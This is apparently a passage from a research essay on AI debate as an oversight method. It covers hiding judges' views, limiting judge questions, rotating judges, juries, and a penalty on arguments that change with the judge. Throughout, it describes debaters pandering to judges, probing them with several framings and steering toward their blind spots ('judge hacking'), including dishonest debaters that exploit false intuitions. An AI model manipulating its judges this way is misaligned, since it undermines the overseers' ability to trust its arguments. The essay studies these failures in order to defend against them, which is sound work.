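Most of the difference comes from the second step. In the park example, every appeal wins between 30% and 70% of the time with either type of judge, so moving the estimate all the way from one type to the other changes an appeal's win rate by at most 40 points, not 100. The estimate moves by 24 points on average, and 40% of that is 9.6 points. Most of the rest comes from the first step, which assumes the debater would have made the same appeal without the cue. It would actually have made the common appeal, whose win rate across the pool is one point higher than the care appeal's and nine points higher than the order appeal's. Averaged over the two guesses, this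 takes off another 4.6 points and leaves five. Pinsker's inequality and the averaging account for only about one point of the gap.

If the designer knows that no appeal's win rate differs by more than 40 points between judge types, the ceiling can shrink in proportion, here to 10 points. The looser ceiling is useful when the designer cannot list the appeals, because it holds for every argument a debater could make. But it guarantees a gain of less than one point only if the cue carries no more than 0.0002 nats of information, about as much as a guess that is right 51% of the time.

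If a model restates a judge's text and knows nothing else about her, the restatement cannot have more mutual information with her type than the original text did. If several cues are independent once her type is known, their combined mutual information with it is at most the sum of their separate amounts, so a designer who has measured the cues from one debate can put an upper bound on what ten debates could reveal.

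The information that real text carries about a judge's type is hard to estimate. A designer can ask a model for the probability that each judge is type A, then average −ln of the probability it gave to the true type. In a pool with 60% type A judges, the uncertainty before any cue is 0.673 nats. If the model's average is 0.547, the text carries at least 0.126 nats. A better guesser might extract more, so an upper bound calculated from this figure holds only against debaters that infer no more than the model did. The estimate also needs many judges, since a leak of 0.0002 nats would be undetectable in a sample of a few hundred.

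Channels overlap in what they reveal about the judge, so testing them by removing one at a time can mislead. If a judge's spelling and her time zone both show that she is British, hiding only one of them leaves the debater just as accurate at guessing this, so each step looks useless. The designer should compare how useful the debater's information is before any concealment and after all of it, then restore one channel at a time to see which ones matter.

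## Letting judges ask questions without revealing their views

Even if a designer hides a judge's name, the debaters still have to read the judge's questions to answer them. Many debate formats let judges write to the debaters between speeches. On a question of values, those messages may be a debater's best guide to the judge's outlook. In the only direct comparison that a search found, people judged no more accurately when they could take part than when they read a finished debate. It used questions with known answers, so it did not measure whether taking part helps on a question like the one about parks.

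### Why formats let judges speak

In the original proposal by Irving and colleagues, the judge reads the exchange and then decides. Michael and colleagues ran pilot debates without judge comments, in which the debaters took turns until both agreed to stop. Debaters were not always sure whether they had answered a point, and could be drawn into arguing it again. Judges sometimes had basic misunderstandings that nobody cleared up. The debates also often ended too early, because the honest debater knew the story and overestimated how clear its case was.

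The researchers therefore gave the judge a turn in every round. In up to 750 characters, the judge could ask for evidence, explain how they understood the debate, or tell a debater what it still had to prove.

One of their transcripts shows how this helps. The debaters disagreed about why a Russian spy in a story sold weapons to some Cubans. Debater A said the spy wanted scapegoats, and debater B said he wanted to make trouble for the Americans. The judge at first leaned toward B, asked both for particular passages, and then told A that if the spy was trying to frame the Cubans, "then yeah you win." A replied with a passage in which the spy planted the Cubans' invoice in a stolen car. The judge's probability for A's answer, which was correct, rose from 30% to 60% to 99%.

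The judge had told A exactly what evidence was missing. On the park question, the debater would learn from a similar message which value to appeal to.

### What interaction adds

In Michael and colleagues' experiment, judges could write to the advisers in both debate and consultancy, so the finding that debate beat consultancy does not measure the effect of interaction. The researchers suggest that interaction helps explain why their debates worked when earlier ones had not. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), judges who read debates without asking questions were no more accurate than judges who saw no arguments. But those debates were also shorter, and the judges could skim the source text, so interaction may not have made the difference.

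Khan, Hughes and colleagues compared static and interactive debates in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. In static debates, human judges read a finished transcript and chose an answer. In interactive debates, they could also write a message after each round that both debaters could read. Accuracy was identical in the two formats. This surprised the researchers, who had expected judges to steer the debates toward whatever they were unsure about.

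The experiment could by chance have missed a difference of about six percentage points between the two kinds of debate, if its 953 judgments were divided evenly among the four formats. It could probably have missed an even larger difference, since only 21 people judged and they all worked on the same 47 questions.

The judges' mistakes suggest why questions added so little. In 67% of the debates that judges got wrong, the debater with the right answer had chosen its quotations poorly. It had failed to address the judge's question in only 5%, although that share would be higher among interactive debates alone. Questions mattered more in consultancy, where there is no opponent with a reason to produce the important evidence. In 74% of consultancy mistakes, the judge could not get that evidence out of a dishonest adviser.

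On a larger set of 400 questions, every LLM judge that Khan and colleagues tested was less accurate after interactive debates than after static ones. GPT-4-Turbo wrote all the judge messages, so the other models were reading answers to questions they had not asked.

Later work has not settled whether judge questions improve debate. Rahman and colleagues let judges question the debaters about COVID-19 claims, but had no static debates for comparison. In Carro and colleagues' 2026 comparison of debate and consultancy, judges could ask questions only in consultancy, yet only debate made people more accurate. Debate can therefore work without judge questions, but the study doesn't show whether questions would have improved it. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025), which concerns questions with no agreed answer, left out judge questions on the understanding that earlier studies favored debates without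 them. Khan and colleagues' results support that choice for LLM judges but show no difference for people.

Giving judges a turn can also let them decide when a debate ends. Michael and colleagues found that in a quarter of the human debates that judges got wrong, the judge had stopped after one round. They suggest requiring at least one more round.

### How a question gives the judge away

Some judges state their leaning. When Khan and colleagues trained a model on the debates of Michael and colleagues, they deleted the judge's last message because human judges so often wrote which answer they favored. They also had GPT-4-Turbo judge the transcripts that people had judged. Its confidence matched its accuracy better on interactive debates, and they think this is probably because it could read the human judges' messages, which debaters can read too.

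Debaters sometimes exploit a judge's beliefs. Michael and colleagues found that the dishonest debater played to the judge's false intuition in about seven (29%) of the human debates that judges got wrong. They do not report whether the debaters recognized the intuition from the probabilities that judges displayed.

A judge who keeps her leaning to herself still gives cues through the questions she asks, such as the one about who will clean the park, and the claims she leaves unchallenged. If she demands a source for the cost of clearances but not for a claim about safety, she may already accept the safety claim, or she may have run out of space. Her word choice is also a cue, since "encampment" and "people with nowhere to go" suggest different sympathies.

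The judge's reaction to an earlier appeal may reveal the most. If a debater has argued only from care and the judge replies that the point is fair but beside the question, the debater learns how well that appeal works on her. It can learn the same thing if her displayed probability jumps after the speech. Participants in Michael and colleagues' study concluded from their own practice that judges should hide their frustration. Each of these cues is weak, but a debater can combine them.

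### Debaters that probe

A debater can also get cues about the judge's views by offering several framings of its case and watching which one the judge responds to. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the debater arguing for permission mentions care, order and cost in its opening speech. As before, 60% of judges are type A. A type A judge responds to care 60% of the time, order 15% and cost 25%. A type B judge responds to order 60% of the time, care 15% and cost 25%.

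| What the judge takes up | How often | Debater's estimate that she is type A | Best appeal afterward | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 42% | 86% | Care | 64% |
| Order | 33% | 27% | Order | 59% |
| Cost | 25% | 60% | Common | 55% |

Averaged over the three responses, the debater wins about 60% of the time, five percentage points more than if it always made the common appeal. This assumes that the opening doesn't lower its chances of winning and that the opponent's speeches stay the same. In practice the opponent can read the judge's reply too, which should reduce the gain.

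If openings with several framings win more verdicts, training will reinforce them, even if the debater does not plan to use them to learn the judge's views. Such an opening looks like a thorough argument, so an auditor should check whether later speeches drop the points that the judge ignored.

A sincere clarifying question concerns what the judge needs to know. A debater might ask whether she knows how police clear a camp, or whether "parks" should include playgrounds. Her answer changes how much the debater explains or how both sides interpret the debate question. But if the debater asks whether safety or public order matters more to her, her answer changes only which reasons it gives. A designer can require the debater to state, before the judge answers, how it will use each possible reply. The debater could misreport its plan, but an auditor could compare the plan with its next speech.

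Debaters sometimes need to know a judge's values. Michael and colleagues point out that when people bring their own questions, the right interpretation of an ambiguous question depends on their situation and goals. They suggest letting debaters gather this information before committing to an answer, but warn that a debater might talk the judge into a framing that leads to an answer against her interests. It would be safer to ask her a standard set of questions before the debate and show her answers to both debaters.

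### Ways to restrict the questions

**Questions fixed in advance** reveal nothing about a judge if every debate on the topic uses the same list. A fixed list cannot be adapted to what a debater says, but a designer can add randomly chosen requests. Michael and colleagues' participants suggested that judges in consultancies ask for passages from randomly chosen parts of the story that the consultant had not covered. In the park debate, the judge could ask for a random page of the city's budget for clearances.

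A separate questioner who doesn't vote can write to the debaters, so that the messages reveal the questioner's views instead of the judge's. Khan and colleagues tried this in one form of consultancy, where GPT-4-Turbo asked the questions and a person gave the verdict. They found no significant difference from consultancies in which people asked their own questions. But LLM judges did worse after debates that included GPT-4-Turbo's questions.

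The judge could also question a copy of the debater. In the formal model of *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, the debaters and the judge can question independent copies of either debater that cannot communicate with one another. This is meant to catch lies, since the copies have to give consistent answers without coordinating. It could also help hide the judge's views, because the debater writing the next speech would never see her questions. The copy could still tailor its answer to her question, and the opponent would need a copy of its own to reply.

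In **neutral restatement**, a model rewrites the judge's message to remove her tone and personal details, but it has to keep the subject of her question.

**Late release** holds back the judge's questions until both debaters have submitted their arguments. Each debater then gives a short answer. This prevents them from rewriting their arguments to suit the views her questions reveal, but they can still pander in their answers, and she cannot clear up a misunderstanding early.

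**Factual questions from debaters** can replace some of the judge's own. The idea of cross-examination in AI debate comes from 2019 work at OpenAI, which Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe in *Writeup*. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explains that a debater can erase its opponent's memory of the debate and ask it to commit to whether a proposition is true or false. The answer then goes back into the main debate. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version in which one debater questions a copy of the other from an earlier point in the debate, and the judge sees the answers.

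The judge doesn't have to say anything during these exchanges. In theory, they also extend the problems debate can settle from PSPACE to the larger class NEXP. But each debater asks only what helps its own side. If debaters may also question the judge, their questions must be strictly limited to facts. "Did you know that most people sleeping in the park grew up here?" is factual in form, but the judge's reaction would show whether that matters to her.

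### One exchange about the park

Suppose the debater arguing for permission has said that one permitted area is easier to police than scattered camps. The judge, who is type B, wants to write: "Who cleans it in the morning, and what if somebody refuses to leave? My daughter walks through at eight." The table shows what the debaters would see under each design.

| Design | What the debaters read before finishing their arguments | What the judge loses |
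|---|---|---|
| No restriction | Her whole message | Nothing |
| Questions fixed in advance | "Who will clean the area, and how will the city enforce its rules?" | An answer about eight o'clock, unless the list covers opening hours |
| Separate questioner | A question about free shelter beds, which the questioner found unclear | Answers to her own questions, unless the questioner also thinks of them |
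| Neutral restatement | "Who will clean the area, and by what time? How will the city enforce its rules?" | Very little |
| Late release | Nothing from her | Time to follow up on the answers |
| Factual questions from debaters only | The opponent's question whether the policy pays for daily cleaning, and the answer | Anything that neither debater gains by raising |

The fixed and restated questions are almost the same, but debaters can learn something about the judge from the restated one, which they receive only because she asked it. They learn nothing about her from the fixed one, because they receive it whoever is judging.

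If the whole message lowers the debater's estimate that the judge is type A from 60% to 10%, the debater will expect the order appeal to win 66% of the time. If the restated message lowers the estimate only to 25%, the debater will still expect the order appeal to win 60% of the time, compared with 55% for the common appeal, so it will still tailor. Under the fixed list, the separate questioner or late release, the debater gets no information about the judge's type before it finishes its arguments, so the common appeal remains its best choice.

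For training on contested questions, a designer could combine the fixed list with factual questions that the debaters ask each other, and release the judge's own questions at the end. The judge can still record her probabilities each round, as long as the debaters don't see them. This might bring back the confusion that Michael and colleagues saw in their pilots. To check, the designer can ask judges to privately note each point they don't understand, and count how many are still unclear after the last speeches.

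## Training and judging with many judges instead of one

Even if a debater learns nothing about its current judge, it can learn over thousands of training debates what most judges like. A designer can respond by rotating judges, drawing a different one from the pool for each debate, which changes what training rewards. Another option is a jury, in which several judges vote on the same debate. Both methods reduce the influence of one judge's oddities, but they do little for judges with a minority outlook unless the designer also controls how much weight each type of judge gets.

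### Rotating judges

Suppose each judge in a pool has one favorite appeal, which wins 90% of the time with that judge and 50% with everyone else. If a single judge decides every debate, the debater learns to use that judge's favorite. If each debate goes to one of n judges at random, each favorite appeal wins on average 50% plus 40%/n of the time. The common appeal in the park example wins 55%, so it wins more often than any favorite appeal once the pool has more than eight judges.

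The debater must not know which judge it has, or it could use the appeal each judge favors and win 90% of the time. The designer should also pick the judge at random for every debate. If each judge served for a thousand debates in a row, training would fit the debater to one judge after another, and the finished model would be tailored most to the last one.

Rotating judges does not average out a preference that most of them share. In the park example, a debater trained on a pool that is 80% type A still learns to argue from care every time, because that share is above the 62.5% threshold.

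### Rewarding the debater by its worst-served type

The designer can instead reward the debater according to its win rate with the type of judge it persuades least often. For an appeal a and judge types t, the reward is

R(a) = min_t P(win | a, t)

The care and order appeals each score 30% on this measure and the common appeal scores 55%, so the common appeal is the best choice however many type A judges the pool contains.

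A training run can approximate this in three steps. First, the designer sorts judges into types using a questionnaire whose answers the debaters never see. Second, the designer tracks the debater's recent win rate with each type. Third, the designer gives more weight in training to debates judged by the type with the lowest win rate. If the debater starts by arguing from care, the weight on type B judges rises until type A judges carry less than 62.5% of the total, and the debater switches to the common appeal. If the weight on type A falls below 37.5%, the debater switches to arguing from order, type A becomes the type with the lowest win rate, and its weight rises again.

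In the pool with 80% type A judges, this lowers the debater's average win rate from 62% to 55%. Acceptance of its case rises by 25 points among type B judges and falls by 15 points among type A judges. Some of this drop may be bad for the judges too. If permission is the right policy, fewer type A judges will come to accept it, because they no longer hear the reason they find strongest.

Rare types also make the measure noisy. If a type makes up 2% of the pool, 1,000 debates produce only 20 verdicts from it, and the measured win rate is typically off by about 11 points. More types make this worse. Suppose there are ten types, the debater's true win rate is 55% with each, and the designer has 100 verdicts from each. The lowest measured rate will usually be around 47%, so training will respond to a difference that does not exist. The designer can reduce the noise by recruiting more judges from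 the rare types.

If the reward depends only on the worst-served type of judge, a hostile type can determine it entirely. Suppose a few hostile judges accept the common appeal 5% of the time and an appeal to contempt for the neighbors 10% of the time, while types A and B accept the contempt appeal 20% of the time. The hostile judges are the worst served either way, so the debater learns to appeal to contempt. One remedy is to measure how far each appeal falls short of the best possible result with each type, and to favor the appeal whose largest shortfall is smallest. The common appeal falls 15 points short with types A and B and five points short with the hostile judges, while the contempt appeal falls 50 points short with types A and B, so this method favors the common appeal. To calculate the shortfalls, the designer has to find the best appeal for each type, perhaps by training a separate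 debater to please each one.

Rewarding both debaters this way also breaks the zero-sum rule in the original proposal by Irving and colleagues. When the first debater argues from care, it wins 30% with type B judges and its opponent wins 30% with type A judges, so their worst scores add up to 60%. When it makes the common appeal, the scores are 55% and 45%, which add up to 100%. Both debaters gain from the change, which cannot happen in a zero-sum game. If the opponent instead receives whatever the first debater does not, it earns 70%, its win rate with its best type of judge, when the first debater argues from care. That would reward the opponent for dividing the judges.

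Fixed weights avoid the problem. If the two types count equally, each debate stays zero-sum, the care appeal averages 50%, and the common appeal averages 55%. In this example, the common appeal also does best with any other fixed weight on type A between 37.5% and 62.5%. The designer must choose the weights in advance, and with more types or appeals, equal weights might not be right.

### Several judges voting on one debate

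The usual argument for a jury is Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If each juror is more likely than not to be right, and jurors err independently, a majority vote is right more often than one juror, and larger juries do better. By the same arithmetic, any appeal that each juror is more likely than not to accept wins more often as the jury grows.

The table gives the chance of winning a majority vote when the designer draws the jurors at random and the debater does not know who they are.

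| Jurors | Care, pool 60% type A | Care, pool 80% type A | Common, either pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.0% | 62.0% | 55.0% |
| 3 | 56.0% | 67.7% | 57.5% |
| 9 | 59.8% | 77.4% | 62.1% |

The appeal that works best with one juror also works best with three or nine, so the 62.5% threshold does not change. In the pool that is 80% type A, the advantage of arguing from care grows from seven points with one juror to about 15 with nine. A large jury drawn from a lopsided pool therefore gives the debater more reason to appeal to the majority.

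A debater that knows who is on the jury can win more often than the table shows. Against a three-person jury with two type A judges and one type B, the care appeal wins 61.6% of the time, compared with 57.5% for the common appeal, because the debater needs only the two type A votes. If it always knew the composition, it would win 66.3% of its debates, a gain of nearly nine points. Knowing the type of a single judge adds 15 points, so a jury reduces this advantage but does not remove it. The designer should keep the composition hidden and draw a new jury for every debate, since debaters could learn about a fixed jury from its verdicts.

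Hiding the jury's composition matters less if the jury is balanced by design. Suppose every jury has two judges of each type, and a coin toss settles ties. The care appeal and the order appeal then each win half the time, while the common appeal wins 57.5%, so the debater does best with the common appeal even if it knows the jury's composition. As with worst-type training, the designer has to know the judges' types to build such a jury.

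Rewarding debaters for their share of the votes also reduces the gain from tailoring. With a known jury of two type A judges and one type B, the care appeal wins 56.7% of the votes on average and the common appeal wins 55%, so tailoring gains 1.7 points. It gains 4.1 points when the reward depends on the majority verdict. Kenton and colleagues rewarded vote share, but all eight of their votes came from the same model, so the extra votes added no second outlook.

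Human juries are expensive at the scale of a training run. Liu and colleagues paid each participant $4.50 to judge one debate about a detective story, which they expected to take 15 minutes. At that rate, 100,000 debates would cost $450,000 with one judge each and $1.35 million with three. The larger sum would pay for 300,000 debates with one judge each, which would cover more questions and estimate how well an argument does across the pool of judges at least as precisely. Rotating judges is therefore better for training, and juries make more sense when one verdict will decide something.

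### What happened when people voted

Carro and colleagues also tested juries in their 2026 study of 507 people. For the voting result, they simulated juries by grouping three people who had independently judged the same debate and counting what a majority vote would have decided. Across 72 such groups, the majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% afterward.

Most of that 19-point rise comes from reading the debate, since single judges in the basic debate condition improved by about 16 points. The votes came from three of the study's experiments, in which individuals were right about 59% of the time after the debate. A majority of three independent people with that accuracy would be right about 63% of the time, close to the observed 62.5%. But with only 72 groups, the observed figure could easily be off by 11 points in either direction, so the study is too small to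 show whether voting beat a single judge.

The majority's starting belief affected accuracy far more than voting did. Half of the groups had a majority that began with a false general belief about the topic. After the debate, these groups were right 41.7% of the time, worse than a coin toss, while groups whose majority began with the true belief were right 83.3% of the time. Debate improved both kinds of group, but voting did not cancel the effect of the members' starting beliefs in either.

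Weighting each vote in proportion to the juror's confidence raised accuracy to 65.3%, the best result for people in the study. Among judges who rated their confidence at least 75 out of 100, 74% were right, compared with 61.3% of all judges in the same sample. But the park question has no right answer, so confidence can't indicate accuracy there, and the most confident jurors may simply be the most partisan. Weighting by confidence could then reward a debater for exciting its supporters.

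Discussion did not make human jurors more accurate. In groups of two to four that talked online for three to ten minutes, accuracy was 63.0% before discussion and 62.2% after, while average confidence rose from about 66 to 71. These results are a reason to collect votes separately, which is also cheaper.

The debaters did not know the judges' beliefs, so the experiment does not show how well a group of judges resists a debater that has learned what the group wants to hear.

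### When jurors make the same mistakes

LLM judges are the obvious way to make juries affordable, but in Carro and colleagues' experiments, LLM juries gained much less accuracy than the human groups. Most of these juries consisted of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, some told to hold the true general belief and some the false one. When three judges voted, accuracy rose from 50.5% before the debate to 53.8% after it, a change too small to distinguish from chance. Accuracy near 50% is partly a product of the design, because half of the juries had a majority with the false belief. A jury whose members voted according to their assigned beliefs would therefore be right half the time.

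Discussion slightly lowered accuracy in seven-judge juries of identical models, from 50.9% to 48.1%, but raised it from 58.3% to 64.3% in juries that mixed five models and gave each judge a random demographic persona. The experiment cannot separate the effect of mixing models from the effect of the personas, and it did not test voting in mixed juries.

In juries of three identical models, 25.1% of jurors in the minority changed their answer during discussion, compared with 8.2% of those in the majority. When the jurors had to agree, 53.8% of those in the minority changed their answer. If type B jurors gave way to type A jurors like this, a debater would gain even more from appealing to the majority.

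Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much information a panel of different models adds. Nine LLM judges from seven developers labeled 1,000 pairs of sentences according to whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was the label most of 100 people had chosen. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Kohli then simulated judges with the same individual error rates but independent errors, allowing for some items being harder than others. Their majority vote was right about 94% of the time.

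The missing accuracy comes from judges being wrong about the same items. Kohli converts this into a number of effective votes using a formula from survey statistics:

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ̄)

Here k is the number of judges and φ̄ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. It is 0 if one judge's errors say nothing about another's, and 1 if the two always err together. The nine models had an average correlation of 0.391, so

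n_eff = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

Nine judges were worth about two independent ones. As the number of judges k grows, that effective number approaches 1/φ̄, where φ̄ is the average correlation between judges, so even an unlimited number of judges with this correlation would be worth fewer than 2.6 independent judges. Halving the correlation to about 0.2 would make nine judges worth about 3.5.

Choosing models from different developers did not stop them from making similar errors. The most similar pair was a Claude model and a Gemini model, with a correlation of 0.603. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Dropping Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the panel's accuracy by 1.3 points. Weighting the votes by each model's accuracy, which requires knowing the right answers, closed at most 11% of the gap across the tasks. Kohli also tried a task closer to judging, in which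 the panel chose the better of two responses. The panel was right more often, at 92.7%, but its nine votes were worth only two independent votes.

Human panels did better. Kohli estimates that ten people labeling the same sentences were worth between 4 and 5.8 independent votes. The comparison somewhat favors people, because the right answer was defined as the majority opinion of people. These were also labeling tasks with no debaters, and no one was looking for arguments that all nine judges would wrongly accept. Training a debater amounts to such a search, so a jury's errors could be more correlated in real debates than in this test.

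Other results also suggest that panels of models add little. In *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026), small models checked answers against a reference solution. The best single model was right 89.55% of the time, and a three-model jury added 0.06 points. But an easy checking task leaves less room for improvement than a debate about values would.

How often jurors disagree does not show whether they are independent. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), an AI jury judged 60 debates between different models and was unanimous in only 38.3% of its decisions. The researchers treated the jury as unreliable and left it out of their main findings. Kohli's nine models were unanimous even less often, on 31.9% of items, although their errors were closely correlated. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges who all agreed would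 almost never have been wrong. To measure correlated errors, a designer needs questions with known answers. On the park question, the nearest substitute is to compare how jurors with different questionnaire answers vote on the same transcripts.

### Voudouris's proposal for debate by jury

In the Cambridge talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris (2026), a cognitive scientist at AISI, proposed juries of people as a partial remedy for judge hacking. If a judge makes systematic errors, debaters can steer their arguments toward the judge's blind spots. Juries help when the jurors' errors are mostly unrelated, but Voudouris warns that when jurors share a bias, combining their votes can amplify it.

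In Liu and colleagues' detective-story debates, rhetorical tricks produced an 8.6-point gain. If a debater that would otherwise win half its debates got the same gain, each juror would accept its case 58.6% of the time. If the jurors voted independently and were all equally susceptible, the debater would win a majority vote nearly 63% of the time with three jurors and about 70% with nine. The nine-person jury, meant to protect against one gullible judge, would more than double the gain from the tricks.

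Evidence that jurors' errors are independent on average is less reassuring when debaters can steer the debate. Suppose three jurors make unrelated errors about most factual claims, but all wrongly believe that anyone sleeping outdoors has turned down a shelter bed. A test on randomly chosen claims would find little correlation between their errors. A debater opposing permission, trained on this pool, would learn to bring every debate around to shelter beds. According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris, Witte and Akata argue in a later paper that a jury must be reliable on the worst claims debaters can reach. The 2026 experiments cannot test this because the researchers assigned the statements that debaters argued.

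A value that most jurors share affects the jury's verdict just as a shared mistake does, so the designer has to decide whether a majority preference for care is a bias to correct or the public's view.

### Who belongs in the pool

Most experiments use whatever judges a recruitment platform supplies. Liu and colleagues, and Carro and colleagues, recruited theirs through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Carro and colleagues accepted only people whose first language was English, and both teams excluded people who failed checks or finished too fast. These rules improve the data, but they can also change the mix of outlooks in the pool, so anyone designing debates about values should compare the questionnaire answers of the people excluded with those of the people kept.

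When their groups were unbalanced, Carro and colleagues removed randomly chosen responses so that about half of the judges began with the true belief and half with the false one. This was a sensible way to measure how debate changes beliefs in both directions. In a debate about parks, balancing care-first and order-first judges the same way would determine how much each outlook counts. Leaving the pool alone would also be a choice, because the recruitment platform's mix of judges would then determine how much each outlook counts.

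When the verdict advises the city council, a pool of judges that mirrors the city's residents makes sense, because the council answers to them. The council should also see how each type of judge voted. The case for giving each type equal weight is stronger when the verdicts are used to train a model that will answer people everywhere, because the city's majority has no special claim on those answers. But equal weights give a small group as much influence as a large one, and people could gain influence by persuading the designer to count them as a separate type.

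The list of types also determines which judges can be badly served without anyone noticing. Suppose the designer sorts judges only by whether they put care or order first, and one judge in ten of each type lives beside a park. If those neighbors accept the common appeal 30% of the time and everyone else accepts it 57.8% of the time, both types show a win rate of 55%, so worst-type training would have no gap to correct. The relevant division may be one that people discover only by asking judges why they voted as they did, rather than a convenient category such as age, religion or politics. Carro and colleagues' mixed juries used different models with randomly assigned disability, religion, race, gender and politics. None of these measures whether a juror puts care or order first.

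The developer training the debater should not make these decisions alone, because it gains if its model wins arguments with its most valuable customers. An outside panel could set the categories and weights, and it could include people the policy affects, among them those who sleep in the parks. The panel would still have to decide whether to admit judges who can be persuaded only by contempt for others. If it excludes them, it should publish the rule so that people can check whether the rule also excludes unpopular but reasonable views.

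Publishing the judge pool's overall makeup does little harm, since a debater will learn it from the verdicts anyway. If the published shares show that one type of judge makes up enough of the pool for an appeal to that type to beat an appeal meant for all judges, readers can tell that rotating the judges, with no other safeguard, will teach the debater to tailor its arguments to that type.

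## Penalizing arguments that change with the judge

Rotating judges does not stop a debater that can recognize types of judge from tailoring its arguments to each type. A designer can discourage this with an audience-invariance penalty, which lowers a debater's reward if its arguments change when only the judge has changed. In the park example, a small penalty removes the gain from full tailoring, but some partial tailoring still raises the debater's reward until the penalty is more than eight times as large. The penalty does not affect a debater that makes the same slanted appeal to every judge. Apparently nobody has tried it on AI debaters, so the closest evidence is from consistency training, which researchers use to reduce sycophancy.

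### Definition and procedure

The debater's reward becomes

Reward = P(win) − β × I(C; F)

C is the cue the debater receives, F is the feature of its argument that the designer measures, and β is the weight of the penalty. I(C; F) is the mutual information between C and F, or how much an observer learns about the cue by seeing the feature. This information is zero if the debater makes each appeal equally often whatever the cue. It is measured in bits, and one bit equals 0.693 nats.

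Suppose the debater knows each judge's type and makes the care appeal to type A and the order appeal to type B. Anyone who sees the appeal then knows the type, so the mutual information equals the uncertainty about the type in a pool with 60% type A judges:

−0.6 × log₂ 0.6 − 0.4 × log₂ 0.4 = 0.971 bits

*Position* (2026) describes a similar measurement for assistants. Researchers change only the preference the user states and record how far the answer moves toward it. For a debater, the training procedure has five steps.

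1. Take one question, one side and a fixed set of opponent's speeches, and write versions of the prompt that differ only in the judge's cues.
2. Have the debater write several arguments for each version.
3. Label the chosen feature of each argument, for instance which appeal it makes, without looking at the cue.
4. Count how often each label occurs with each cue, and how often it occurs across the whole pool.
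5. From the reward for each argument, subtract β × log₂(frequency with this cue ÷ frequency across the pool).

On average over all the arguments, the last step subtracts β times the mutual information. A fully tailored debater is penalized for 0.74 bits when it makes the care appeal to a type A judge and 1.32 bits when it makes the order appeal to a type B judge. The second penalty is larger because the order appeal is rarer. The calculation holds the opponent's speeches fixed because a debater should be free to answer an opponent that says different things to different judges.

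The swapped cues need to be clear enough for the debater to act on. Jain and colleagues found that assistants reflected users' politics more only when they had guessed those politics well. Swapping vague cues may therefore show no difference in a debater's arguments, even if the debater would tailor them to clear cues.

Small samples make the penalty too large. If a debater chooses among three appeals at random and the designer labels 16 arguments split between two cues, chance differences alone will look like about 0.09 bits of information. The debater could avoid this by always making the same appeal, so the penalty would discourage variety as well as tailoring. With 256 arguments, the error is under 0.006 bits, but generating them takes 16 times as much computation.

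### Choosing the weight

When judge types are known, full tailoring wins 70% of debates and the common appeal wins 55%. Full tailoring therefore gains 0.15 in win rate but is penalized for 0.971 bits, so it scores worse than the common appeal when β is above 0.15 / 0.971, or about 0.154 per bit.

But the debater can also tailor some of the time. At a weight of 0.2, its best policy is to use the care appeal with eight in nine type A judges and one in three type B judges, and the order appeal with the rest. It wins 62% of debates and is penalized for 0.249 bits, so its reward is 0.57, compared with 0.506 for full tailoring. The table gives the best policy at several weights.

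| Weight per bit | Best policy | Win rate | Information | Reward after penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Care to type A, order to type B | 70.0% | 0.971 bits | 0.700 |
| 0.1 | Care to 96% of type A, order to 91% of type B | 67.6% | 0.648 bits | 0.612 |
| 0.2 | Care to 89% of type A, order to 67% of type B | 62.0% | 0.249 bits | 0.570 |
| 0.3 | Care to 49% of type A and 27% of type B, common to the rest | 56.6% | 0.034 bits | 0.556 |
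| 0.5 | Care to 36% of type A and 25% of type B, common to the rest | 55.8% | 0.011 bits | 0.552 |
| 1.31 or more | Common to everyone | 55.0% | 0 | 0.550 |

Economists study the same problem under the name rational inattention. In *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (2017), a person maximizes expected payoff minus the cost of information, which is a unit cost times mutual information. This is the penalized debater's reward, with β as the unit cost. According to *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model* (2026), Caplin and colleagues (2019) derived the necessary and sufficient conditions for an optimal choice, including which options are never chosen.

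For the debater, let μ(t) be the share of judges of type t, w(a, t) the win rate of appeal a with that type, and p(a) the share of all debates in which the debater makes appeal a. The policy is optimal if, for every appeal a,

Σ_t μ(t) × 2^(w(a,t)/β) / Σ_b p(b) × 2^(w(b,t)/β) ≤ 1

with equality for every appeal the debater uses. When it makes each appeal, it should also favor the judge types with whom that appeal wins more, in proportion to 2^(w(a,t)/β). At a weight of 0.2, the best policy makes the care appeal in two thirds of debates and the order appeal in one third. The left side is then 1 for care, 1 for order and 0.95 for common, so the debater has no use for the common appeal.

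To find the weight that ends all tailoring, suppose the debater makes only the common appeal. The condition for leaving out the care appeal becomes

0.6 × 2^(0.15/β) + 0.4 × 2^(−0.25/β) ≤ 1

The two sides are equal at β ≈ 1.31. The order appeal easily meets its own condition at that weight, so above about 1.3 per bit the debater does best to make the common appeal every time. No optimal policy in the table mixes more than two appeals. This follows from a result proved in *Modeling information acquisition* (2025), that an optimal rule needs no more actions than there are states. The states here are the two judge types.

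A designer probably does not need a penalty weight of 1.3. At 0.3, tailoring adds only 1.6 points to the win rate and 0.6 points to the reward after the penalty. A steady advantage of that size can still affect a long training run, so a lower weight mostly makes the debater learn to tailor more slowly and to a lesser degree.

The penalty needs less weight when the debater's cues about the judge are weaker. If the debater guesses the judge's type correctly 75% of the time, acting on every guess gains five points, and the argument carries 0.993 bits of information about the guess. A weight above 0.05 makes always tailoring worse than using the common appeal, and a weight above about 0.32 ends partial tailoring too. Hiding information about the judge therefore works well alongside penalizing the debater. The weights scale with the win rates, so if tailoring gained half as much with every appeal,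 half the weight would have the same effect. The designer won't know the win rates and will have to raise the weight until a swap test shows little difference between arguments.

### What to measure

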